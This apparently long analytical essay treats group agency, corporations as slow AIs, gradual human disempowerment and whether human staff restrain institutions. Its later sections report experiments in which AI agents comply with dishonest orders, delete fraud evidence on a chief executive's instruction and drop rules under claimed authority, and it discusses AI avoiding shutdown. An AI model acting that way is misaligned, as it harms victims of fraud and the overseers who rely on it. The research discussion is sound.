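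Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that firms can be moral agents in Kant's sense, bound by moral obligations, without being conscious. She considers three increasingly demanding accounts of this sort of agency and concludes that corporate agents can satisfy each of them. If she is right, AI agents don't have to be conscious to be moral agents either. But some people will think that understanding a moral reason requires consciousness, and they can say that a firm's conscious employees supply whatever understanding it has. Her argument doesn't show that an agent without such employees could be a moral agent.

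### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

Organisations are unlikely to replace all their members at once, so there will probably be many groups made up of both people and AI agents. One of the two themes of the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 conference was whether AI systems can be members of group agents. An AI system that only drafts letters for a committee looks like equipment, but if the committee counts the system's opinion as a vote, the system is doing what a member does, even if we don't call it one.

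In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. He thinks an agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet lacks this grasp, and he notes that many philosophers say the same of current AI systems. A company made up of humans has it, because it can grasp moral considerations through its members, just as it builds planes through them.

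On his view, the future Boeing would not lose its moral grasp just because some of its members were AI agents, since the remaining people could still provide it. But he argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, which requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. Suppose AI agents inspect the bolts on an aircraft door and approve the aircraft for delivery. The company also employs an excellent ethics officer, but she deals with advertising and never hears about the bolts. She has no influence on the inspection, so it matters which decisions people are involved in as well as how many people the company has.

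Storrs-Fox argues against ignoring the AI agents in a mixed group and treating the people as a smaller group agent of their own. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, are not a group agent, because they have no shared goals or coordinated actions apart from the company's. They would not become one if AI agents took over the jobs of all the right-handed employees.

This is convincing when the remaining people are scattered through the organisation, but less so if they all sit on the board. A human board has its own meetings, votes and minutes, so it could be a group agent even if AI agents did all the other work in the company. It might then be better to describe the board as an author and the AI agents as actors who carry out its commission. However, the board would need to know enough about their work to set sensible limits.

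Storrs-Fox's argument also depends on AI agents lacking moral grasp, which he claims only of current and near-future systems. If a later system had moral grasp, a group could be culpable without having people in the right places, though its decisions would still depend less on what any human thought.

### Replacing the judges one at a time

In the case of the three judges, Judge 1 found a valid contract but no breach, Judge 2 found a breach but no valid contract, and Judge 3 found both. The court deduces its verdict from the votes on those two premises. Suppose it replaces the judges, one at a time, with copies of a single AI model. Assume for now that copies given the same papers always reach the same findings, though real copies may not.

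| Panel | What happens when members disagree on a premise? | Can the human judges decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges | Two judges outvote the third | Always |
| Two judges, one copy | The copy sides with one judge or joins neither | Only if they agree |
| One judge, two copies | The copies outvote the judge | Never |
| Three copies | The copies don't disagree | Never |

Suppose the model replaces Judge 3. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about both the contract and the breach, so the model's vote decides both issues. If it votes that there was a contract and a breach, the court finds the defendant liable even though neither human judge thinks he is. The court's attitudes still supervene on its members' attitudes if we count the model as a member. But they no longer supervene on the human members' attitudes, because the verdict could change while both judges' views stayed the same.

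The human judges still have some influence. If one of them persuades the other that there was no valid contract, they can outvote the model and the defendant will win. The model decides this case only because they disagree. That is some comfort, although judges are most likely to disagree on hard cases.

The second replacement matters much more because two copies that always agree will always form a majority, whatever the remaining judge thinks. In the terms of the impossibility theorem, the model is now a dictator, although the panel still has a human member. She can write a powerful dissent, but she cannot use her moral grasp to affect the verdict by voting, so she seems to be in the wrong position by Storrs-Fox's standard.

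The court could put her in a better position by requiring her consent before any verdict takes effect. Hobbes warns that if every member of an assembly has a veto, it will often become "a mute person", unable to act when it most needs to. Giving only one of the three judges a veto is less likely to paralyse the court, though it can still leave a case undecided. The veto also helps only if she reads the papers and is willing to stand by her own view, unlike many people in the simulated drone-strike experiment.

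With the third replacement, the discursive dilemma disappears, because the court is now counting one set of opinions three times. The court will be consistent as long as the model is. But its unanimous verdict is no more likely to be right than a single opinion, because Condorcet's jury theorem depends on voters making their mistakes independently.

Hobbes asks why bees and ants can live together without a government while humans need one. His answer is partly that these insects agree naturally and don't find fault with how the others run things. People do find fault, so they have to create agreement by a covenant and maintain it by force. The three copies resemble the bees because they have only one judgement, so they don't need a procedure for combining different ones. But one reason to have three judges is that one of them may find a fault that the others missed.

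In practice, the copies may disagree, because developers often build some randomness into how a model chooses its words. Suppose each copy has a 60 per cent chance of finding a valid contract and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of finding a breach. A majority will then find each premise true about 65 per cent of the time, and the court will hold the defendant liable in about 42 per cent of runs. The three copies might disagree in exactly the way the original judges did. But if the court ran them again on the same papers, it might get a different verdict even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

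Human justice also involves luck, because a case may depend on which judges hear it. But a judge who thinks there was no contract can usually explain why and try to persuade her colleagues. To make disagreement between AI judges less arbitrary, the court could use models from different developers, or tell one copy to read contracts strictly and another to read them generously. This might well work better than using identical copies, but it would give whoever wrote the instructions considerable control over where the panel divided, just as choosing the premises can give someone control over a human group.

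So humans still influence even the panel of three copies. Officials choose the model and write its instructions, and the developer has already shaped its values. If officials want contracts read more strictly, they can change every panel that uses the model in an afternoon. A minister who wanted the same change from human judges would have to persuade or replace hundreds of them. This influence is causal, but it may give the people who have it far more power than any member of the old court had. Unlike those members, they would be setting a policy for thousands of cases without having heard the evidence in any of them. Causal influence can make decisions depend on human judgement, as membership does, but the judgement may come from different people and at a different time.

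The panel's authority is easier to preserve than its dependence on the judges. A judge in Hobbes's state gets her authority from the sovereign, who can presumably give it to someone else. If parliament passed a law making the copies' verdicts binding, Hobbes could say that the subjects had authorised parliament and parliament had commissioned the panel. Some subjects may dislike having a machine decide their case, but on Hobbes's account their dislike doesn't cancel the panel's commission, just as a vote against the sovereign doesn't cancel the sovereign's authority. Parliament could also narrow the panel's powers or bring back the human judges.

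If the copies replaced parliament, there would no longer be a human assembly above them to limit or withdraw their commission, and the subjects would have to authorise them directly. Hobbes's covenant might allow this, but most people have never made such a covenant with their own state, let alone with an AI system. They at least share the state with the humans who decide for them, and can sometimes take those people's places.

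## Do corporations show how a very capable AI would behave?

Nobody has seen how an AI far more capable than people would behave if it had its own goals and the power to pursue them. Several writers think corporations give us a good idea. In their view, a large company is already a kind of AI, one that runs slowly on people instead of quickly on computers and puts money ahead of nearly everything else. Critics reply that a company relies on human minds, so it has limits that an AI might not share.

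### Corporations as slow AIs

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made the comparison in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). Like List and Pettit, he counts companies as agents, and he calls them intelligent because they make plans and solve problems. He cites Apple, which got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, to show that a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member. Kuipers thought robots were very unlikely to take over the world, but he took seriously the possibility that companies would subjugate people. He thought humans would survive this, as chickens and dairy cows have survived farming.

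The science-fiction writer Charles Stross explains why companies with very different purposes all pursue money in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a December 2017 talk. A company may want to build electric cars or sell life insurance, but if it makes no money, it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up using all the metal in the solar system. Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs", and he teases Elon Musk for fearing paperclip maximisers while running Tesla, which Stross calls a battery maximiser.

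In Kuipers's evolutionary version of the argument, companies that fail to protect their wealth disappear, so the ones that remain tend to act as if they were determined to survive. He adds that a robot may have no such drive, because its designers don't have to include one. This difference weakens the comparison, but instrumental convergence partly answers it. An AI whose only goal was to finish a task would still have a reason to avoid being switched off first.

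Neither Kuipers nor Stross thinks companies have only one goal. Stross says they also try to expand and to satisfy whoever is in charge. Kuipers disputes the common belief that the law forces companies to put profit first. In 2010 a Delaware court did rule against Craigslist's directors, who had tried to protect the company's culture at a shareholder's expense. But Kuipers reads the law as letting directors consider workers, customers and the environment, provided they can justify this as good for shareholders in the long run.

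Kuipers thinks companies can and should become responsible members of society, perhaps by relying on the moral sense of their employees. Stross thinks companies have captured democratic institutions and the usual ways of restraining them are failing, and he says he has no solution.

### Would a cleverer agent think again?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the comparison to cast doubt on fears about AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discusses Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang finds it strange that such an AI could solve problems no human can but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the missing ability "insight", psychologists' term for recognising one's own condition. He thinks companies lack it too, because capitalism doesn't reward the people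 in charge for using their own judgement about what is good. For example, Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the repayments from their earnings. Chiang concludes that technologists imagine a ruthless AI because they are used to ruthless companies, and that these companies need to change.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that companies and future AIs might both pursue a goal relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value. But he points out that companies do this because of their incentives, not out of ignorance. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. If so, giving an AI more insight wouldn't necessarily help. An AI could understand exactly why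 people hated its plan and still carry it out because it didn't share their goals.

Chiang also says that superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form, from a kindly genie to a mathematician that spends all its time on obscure theorems. Stross's account of companies suggests that even the mathematician might not be safe. It could prove more theorems if it had more computers, just as a brewer and an insurer both do better with more money. This doesn't show that the AI would seize anybody's computers, since it might care about people as well as theorems. But a harmless-sounding goal is not enough to make an agent harmless, and Chiang's own examples of companies support that.

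### Work that needs one mind

Even if companies and AIs have similar motives, they may have very different abilities. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website about AI alignment, compares them ability by ability. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because the engineers can divide up the work. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played the board game Go little better than its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won an internet game against a "World" team that chose its moves by vote.

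The World team had a problem similar to the one List and Pettit's political party had with its impossible budget. The moves in a chess plan depend on each other, but a majority might vote for the first move of one plan and then the second move of another.

Companies can try to get round this by asking many people for a complete plan and picking the best, but the returns diminish quickly. If the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 plans will score about 115 on average, the best of 100 about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 132. The managers also have to recognise the best plan. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first took one of its best moves for a mistake, so a committee of Go players would probably have voted against it.

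Corporations have this limit partly because they are made of humans, who can share their thoughts only by talking, writing and drawing. An AI developer can instead build a larger model, so that more of the work happens inside one system. Chiang notes that AlphaGo's successor became the world's best Go player within days just by playing against itself, which no company of Go players could have done.

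Today's swarms of AI agents are more like companies in this respect, because the agents send each other messages and someone or something has to sort the good ideas from the bad. The success of OpenAI's mathematical swarm suggests that swarms can do work people associate with lone geniuses. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, but OpenAI's agents may have been better than average mathematicians. Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Nobody can check a business strategy or a foreign policy in the same way before trying it.

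### Speed and numbers

Hiring more people lets a company do more work at once, but it doesn't make any of them think faster. AISafety.info gives the example of an operating system, which no number of programmers could write in a minute. A company is usually slower than its members, because they have to consult each other before it acts.

Software doesn't have this limit, though the size of a swarm is not good evidence of its speed. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked for three days, they put in 30,000 days of work, which would take one agent more than 80 years. A company with 10,000 employees would put in the same amount in three days, or somewhat less because people need to sleep. The time each step takes matters more. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent sent another an order with a six-minute deadline, which is too short for most committees to meet.

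Fast thinking helps less when a project depends on slow events. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product, 80 for thinking and writing and 20 for tests that nobody can speed up. If AI agents did the thinking and writing 100 times as fast, the project would still take almost 21 days, which is only about five times as fast. A project that had to wait for a harvest or a court ruling would speed up even less.

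However, speed could matter a great deal in a competition between AI systems. Arbital gives the example of an AI project two months ahead of the next. Two months is a small lead for a company, because its rivals think as fast as it does. But if the leading AI thought 100 times as fast as people, it could do more than 16 years' worth of human thinking before the second project caught up. How much it would gain depends on whether more thinking kept producing useful results, which nobody knows.

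Companies are slow compared with computers, but not slow enough to be safe. Stross points out that Uber had operated for eight years and spread around the world before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. If governments struggle to keep up with agents that think at human speed, they will presumably struggle more with faster ones.

AI models are also easier to copy than companies, though companies are easier to copy than people. Kuipers observes that people can create, split and merge companies in ways that have no parallel for human beings. But anyone who registered a second Boeing would still have to recruit and train its engineers, whereas a copy of an AI model already has all the skills of the original. The main limits on copying a model are computers and the money to run them. The known swarms of 2026, with about 1,200 agents in July and 10,000 in September,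 are no larger than the workforce of a big company. However, a developer can assemble such a swarm without having to find 10,000 candidates, and can switch it off when the job is done.

### Can a company improve its own mind?

Some people who worry about superintelligence expect an AI to improve its own design, use its greater ability to improve that design again, and so become vastly more capable. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations already do something similar. They hire analysts and buy software to make better decisions, so they are more intelligent than any human and try to become more so.

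Arbital disagrees, saying companies show little interest in improving how they think. For example, very few use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital suggests this may be because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts to improve a company's thinking also tend to produce more bureaucracy rather than better executives.

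Arbital may be too dismissive, since accounting, computers and scientific research have made companies much more capable than they were in 1800. But these improved companies' tools and methods. Most of a company's thinking still happens in human brains, which it cannot redesign, so this limit does come from having human members.

AI agents still have only a limited ability to redesign themselves. An agent generally can't retrain its own model during a task, but it can leave notes and tools for later agents, much as a company updates its manuals. Developers use AI models to help build new ones, but people still decide what to train and release. An AI company is a difficult case for both sides because it can redesign some of the minds it relies on, a power that Arbital says corporations lack, but only because those minds aren't human.

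### Acting as one

Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which does everything for the sake of paperclips, a company is made up of people who all care about things other than its profits. They may therefore restrain it even if their motives aren't noble. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a profitable deal because she might be personally liable for it. Killing a rival's chief executive might benefit a company, but whoever arranged the murder would risk prison for a small share of the benefit. Even tobacco companies, which have done great harm to their customers, employ people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

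According to Arbital, a superintelligent AI would differ from a corporation because it could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. The copies would have no careers or families to protect, and if they all had the same goal, none would have a reason to hold back.

The agents of 2026 don't cooperate nearly so well, as the refusals at Hugging Face showed. But they fail to act together for a different reason than people in a company do. The executive holds back because she has her own interests, and no amount of training is likely to make her indifferent to prison. As far as anyone can tell, the agents disagreed because they had different information or interpreted it differently. Developers can work on that problem, and OpenAI already trains some models to pursue objectives together. We can reasonably expect swarms to become better coordinated, although "perfectly cooperative" remains a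 prediction. Better coordination would also remove some of the disagreement that kept part of the Hugging Face swarm out of the attack.

### What the record of companies proves

Companies are more capable than any individual and often pursue goals that most people don't share, but they have not wiped anybody out, so one might infer that a very capable AI would be no more dangerous than a company. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* reports that Katja Grace, in an article on the case for AI risk, treats this record as a reason to doubt that case. The paper answers that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and that the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, just as they should come from the most powerful AI systems.

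That answer makes the record look worse, because states, unlike companies, have nuclear weapons. But states also consist of people, so their record has the same weakness as evidence about AI. Companies and states have had to act at human speed, through members with their own interests, and among rivals with similar abilities. Their record is fairly good evidence about AI agents that share these limits, but it gets weaker with each limit an agent escapes. So Grace's argument counts somewhat against the idea that any capable agent with the wrong goals will be catastrophic, but much less against worries about an AI that is faster and more united than its rivals.

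Others draw the opposite conclusion, that companies are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Chiang comes close to this when he says people should worry about Google's power over online business and not about its AI research. Alexander compares Chiang's reasoning to the claim that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because stars are the real fusion power plants. If companies resemble dangerous AIs, that is a reason to think such AIs are possible. To show that only companies are dangerous, Chiang would need a separate argument that a superintelligent AI would be harmless or is very unlikely. However, Alexander's reply doesn't affect Chiang's advice that companies should change, which could be good whether or not AI is dangerous.

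The two dangers are also hard to separate, because companies build most AI systems and decide what they are for. Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. Kuipers thought companies might plausibly work towards this if they saw human labour only as a means. Such a corporation would still need revenue to survive, but it would have no employees to slow it down or refuse to cooperate. It would also have no human members whose moral sense it could draw on, so it could not use the remedy Kuipers proposed for ordinary companies.

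## Do the people inside states and corporations restrain them, and what if AI replaces them?

Unlike Kuipers's imaginary corporation, real states and corporations have always had people inside them who could refuse an order. A government needs soldiers and taxpayers to fight a war, and a company can't hide a fraud unless its accountants keep quiet. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on their cooperation, and that AI could end this dependence even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly.

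### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. The first is that governments, economies and other large systems are broadly "aligned", meaning that they give people what they want, but that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees it. They don't mean that the systems are just. States have murdered their own citizens, and markets have traded in slaves.

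Their second claim is that people keep these systems aligned both deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying to. Kulveit and colleagues call the unintended influence implicit alignment. Institutions tend to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and obedience. A café sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody wants their labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even dictators need staff, and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of some 16 million.

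The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken if AI does the work. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with software overnight. People could still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

The fourth claim is that where institutions already profit from harming people, as tobacco companies do, AI will help them do it more effectively. The fifth is that power in one system can be used to gain power in another, so a company that gets rich through automation can lobby against limits on automation. The sixth is that if the economy, culture and the state all gradually stop serving people's interests at the same time, people will end up unable to influence any of them. They might be comfortable but powerless, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land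 and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could plausibly end in human extinction.

All of this can happen without an AI system rebelling. Suppose a tax ministry replaces its inspectors with AI agents that do whatever the minister asks. The agents don't want power or anything else for themselves. But a minister who wants to investigate every opposition donor no longer has to find inspectors willing to do it.

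Governments and companies could keep their human staff, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those that do to lose out to competitors. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a firm that doesn't, and a state may likewise worry about falling behind its rivals.

The later claims are forecasts that nobody can check yet. The claim about implicit alignment is easier to test because it concerns how institutions have worked until now. It needs a qualification, because being needed only helps people who can withhold what others need from them. Slave owners, for example, depended completely on the work of slaves but did not serve the slaves' interests.

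### Do states that don't need taxes ignore their citizens?

Some states, called rentier states, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, typically oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them to illustrate their argument, which implies that the governments of such states should answer less to their people. But political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect.

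Many oil-rich countries are autocracies, but they might have been autocracies without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 and statistical models that compare each country with itself over time, so that permanent differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Denmark can't distort the result. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

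Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, replied using the same data. They agree that oil did little harm to democracy before the 1970s, but they think that looking at the whole period together hides what happened afterwards. Until 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, at 2007 prices, and as late as 1949 only four did. Outside the West, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when the governments of oil-producing countries nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms and began to receive the money themselves.

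This is when one would expect oil to free governments from depending on their citizens, and Andersen and Ross find that it did. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high in countries without it. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting a country as an oil producer to $500 per person, the rate was five times as high in countries below it.

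They also object that the count of 45 countries lacks a comparison group. A country may become slightly more democratic after finding oil, but if its neighbours without oil become much more democratic over the same period, oil may still have held it back.

The dispute continues. Lall corrected for missing data and got results that support Andersen and Ross, while other researchers who used similar data and methods concluded that the effect after 1980 is not robust. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, but many countries without oil also became more democratic during those years. Their gain relative to the general trend is a better measure. It averaged 9 percentage points after 15 years, and about 20 points for the larger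 producers.

On balance, this is moderate evidence that a government answers more to people when it needs their money. However, these studies mostly test whether autocracies become democracies, whereas the worry about AI in a country like Britain is that an existing democracy would stop answering to its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Oil money may help rulers keep power they already have without helping them take it from voters.

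But oil states still need people for nearly everything except revenue. Saudi Arabia has human soldiers, police officers and judges. A state that used AI for all these jobs would depend on its citizens far less than any oil state does, so the effects may be greater than those seen in oil states.

### How often do people refuse?

A soldier has some power over the state because he can refuse to shoot. This restrains the state only if soldiers sometimes refuse, and the evidence on whether they do is discouraging.

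The best-known experiment is one the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 and had each act as a "teacher" in what they thought was somebody else's experiment. The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give another man a stronger shock each time that man answered wrongly. The shocks were fake, and the other man was working with Milgram. If the teacher hesitated, the man in charge told him that the experiment required him to continue. Of the 40 teachers, 26 went up to 450 volts.

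The participants in the laboratory believed they were hurting one person for an hour. The historian Christopher Browning studied men who took part in mass murder. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, told them that they were going to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and more dropped out once the shooting had begun. Most of the men didn't refuse, though they were free to, and the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day.

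When someone refuses an order, superiors can often find someone else to carry it out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him and sent him to prison, and the army went in without him. Two years later, hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, the plotters had too few others to turn to, and the coup collapsed within days.

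So human staff are an unreliable restraint on the people who command them. But a president who doubts that the army would fire on a crowd may decide not to give the order, and that decision seldom leaves a record. We therefore can't tell from cases where people obeyed how much the possibility of refusal has prevented.

### Who exposes fraud?

People inside an organisation can also restrain it by telling outsiders what it is doing. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. No single group dominated, but employees accounted for about 17 per cent of the detections. That was more than the companies' auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator (7 per cent), even though looking for fraud was part of their job.

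Most of the employees identified by name in the study said they had lost their jobs or suffered in some other way for speaking up. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Nobody knows how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet, and we can't find out from a study of frauds that came to light.

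An AI agent that does a company's accounts would see more of them than any human accountant. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that developers would have to build agents with an awareness of norms before the agents could report anything, because present systems are not designed to detect that what they are doing might be illegal. This seems out of date, or at least too general, because some recent models detect crimes without being told to look for them, though what they do next varies a great deal. The paper also points out that European law protects whistleblowers, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to somebody who leaves the whistleblowing to an AI system.

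### People and AI systems with the same dishonest instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI systems as subordinates. Its main tool is a game in which a participant sees ten die rolls and reports the results. Each report earns as many cents as the number reported, so always reporting a six earns the most.

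The first part of the study covered the people who give the orders. They were much more willing to cheat when they could leave the details to a machine. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write exact rules for a machine, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Only about 15 per cent were honest when they just had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

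The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. The human agents earned a bonus for following the instructions, so refusing cost them money. Both the human agents and the models nearly always followed honest instructions. But when the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary for the public from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

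The team repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to cheat fully, 26 per cent of the human agents obeyed, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 obeyed less often than before, which may mean that models are more careful about offences that people often write about, such as tax evasion.

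These differences grow when an order needs several subordinates to comply. Suppose a dishonest order takes effect only if three subordinates in a row comply, each deciding independently. At the compliance rates from the die game, three people would let it through about 7 per cent of the time and three AI agents about 80 per cent. If the agents were copies of one model and always decided alike, the figure would be 93 per cent. People don't decide independently either, as the men at Józefów showed, and a manager can pick the three most pliable. Still, a bad order can fail at many points in an organisation with many human staff.

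Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to make the models behave better. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the newer models. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. This method is hard to use more widely because someone would have to anticipate each form of cheating and write a ban for it.

The 42 per cent figure may not hold for people in other settings. The human agents were strangers recruited online, and they gave up only a small bonus by refusing. An employee who might lose her job would presumably obey more often, and Milgram's volunteers obeyed more often merely because a man in the room insisted. The tax experiment is a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different task, but the same team ran it. The models are also old by now, and newer ones might be less obedient.

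### Newer models and worse orders

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026, including some that were recent at the time. Each model played an agent that monitored staff messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages indicated that an employee had found evidence of fraud and that the chief executive had badly hurt him. The chief executive then told the agent to get rid of the evidence. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model.

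The agents suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. This is close to the proportion of Milgram's volunteers who went to 450 volts, but only by coincidence, since the two experiments have little else in common. Twelve models suppressed evidence in at least half of their runs. The other four never did, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time. Rivasseau acknowledges that some models may have realised the situation was a test, and he had no human participants for comparison. The instructions also pushed the models towards obedience, but an employer who planned to break the law would give similar instructions, so the result is still relevant.

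The spread of the results matters more than the average. Eleven of the 16 models did the same thing in all ten runs, either suppressing evidence every time or never doing so. Milgram's volunteers differed from one another, and nobody could have predicted which of them would stop. An organisation that uses one model for a thousand jobs may find that all thousand agents refuse an order or that none do. Whoever chooses the model could test for this in advance and choose accordingly, without the uncertainty that might make a human commander hesitate.

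Other experiments suggest that AI agents respond to rank, as people do. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents became far less likely to follow a rule if a manager claimed to authorise an exemption, or if the company's board had ordered them to cut costs. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had pairs of agents of unequal status talk to each other, and found that the lower-status agent was more likely to comply with an unsafe request. The paper compares this to human behaviour. Language models may have learned deference from the human writing they were trained on.

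However, AI agents don't have to be obedient. The four models that never suppressed evidence, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, show that developers can produce agents that refuse. A developer could even make AI agents more principled than the average official, and they would have no salary to lose. But then the developer would be deciding which orders a government's staff will carry out. If the agents instead refuse whatever they themselves consider wrong, the agents hold that power. If they always obey, all the power stays with whoever gives the orders. Human staff avoid this problem to some extent because no single person or company forms all their consciences.

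### How far has replacement gone?

So far, governments seem to use AI mostly to help officials rather than to replace them. The British state, which Dunn investigated for the *New Statesman* in April 2026, has gone further with AI than most people in Britain realise. An unnamed official told him that an act of parliament contains text written by a model. The Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its decisions on interest rates. The Treasury used AI to analyse government departments' bids for money in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set their budgets.

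A civil servant who uses a model to analyse a bid can still object to the result, so this use of AI does not yet cause the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the reasons Dunn gives for the government's enthusiasm are close to those they predicted. Peter Kyle, then technology minister, spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot" for the public sector. Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI, had said that there were no convenient gaps in government for AI to fill, and that the savings would come only from ripping up parts of the state and rebuilding them. A government seems unlikely to save anything like £45 billion while keeping all the people who might object.

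The United States offers an early example of refusal in a military that uses AI. In 2026 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on the use of its models, one against mass surveillance and the other against autonomous weapons. The declaration threatened Anthropic's own contract and would also oblige the department's other suppliers to keep Anthropic's models out of their work for it.

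In this case a supplier refused rather than a soldier, which has some advantages. A supplier can withdraw the whole system, while a soldier who won't take part in surveillance withholds only their own work. A company also has lawyers and can argue its case in public. But a handful of executives made the decision, in advance and in general terms, without facing any particular victim. The department could look for another supplier with fewer scruples, or use a model that anybody can download and run. That would be a bit like replacing General Xu, except that the replacement could do the work of an entire army.

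The department also has a reasonable argument that an elected government shouldn't have to depend on a company that can cut it off in the middle of a war because the two disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. If most people had disliked Anthropic's limits, many of those who praised the company would probably have sided with the department. But the government could have declined to buy the models on those terms without punishing the company. Punishing a supplier for refusing makes the next refusal less likely, just as imprisoning a disobedient general does.

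### Could people keep their influence in other ways?

One objection is that people might still influence institutions as voters, owners or consumers even if AI takes over most work. Kulveit and colleagues consider several versions of this objection.

The state could tax AI companies and share out the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on what users pay for AI models (tokens are the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for). They accept the comparison with oil states and want governments to pass such a tax while those governments still have reasons to look after people.

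But a state living on AI revenue would itself resemble an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution in general shifts the burden from the economy to the state, and that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it than people whose taxes pay for it. The token tax may be less exposed to this problem than other taxes on AI, because Irwin and colleagues would charge it only on final consumption, not on sales between businesses. The revenue would then depend partly on people having money to spend. But if that money came from the state, the state would hardly need them in the way it needs taxpayers now.

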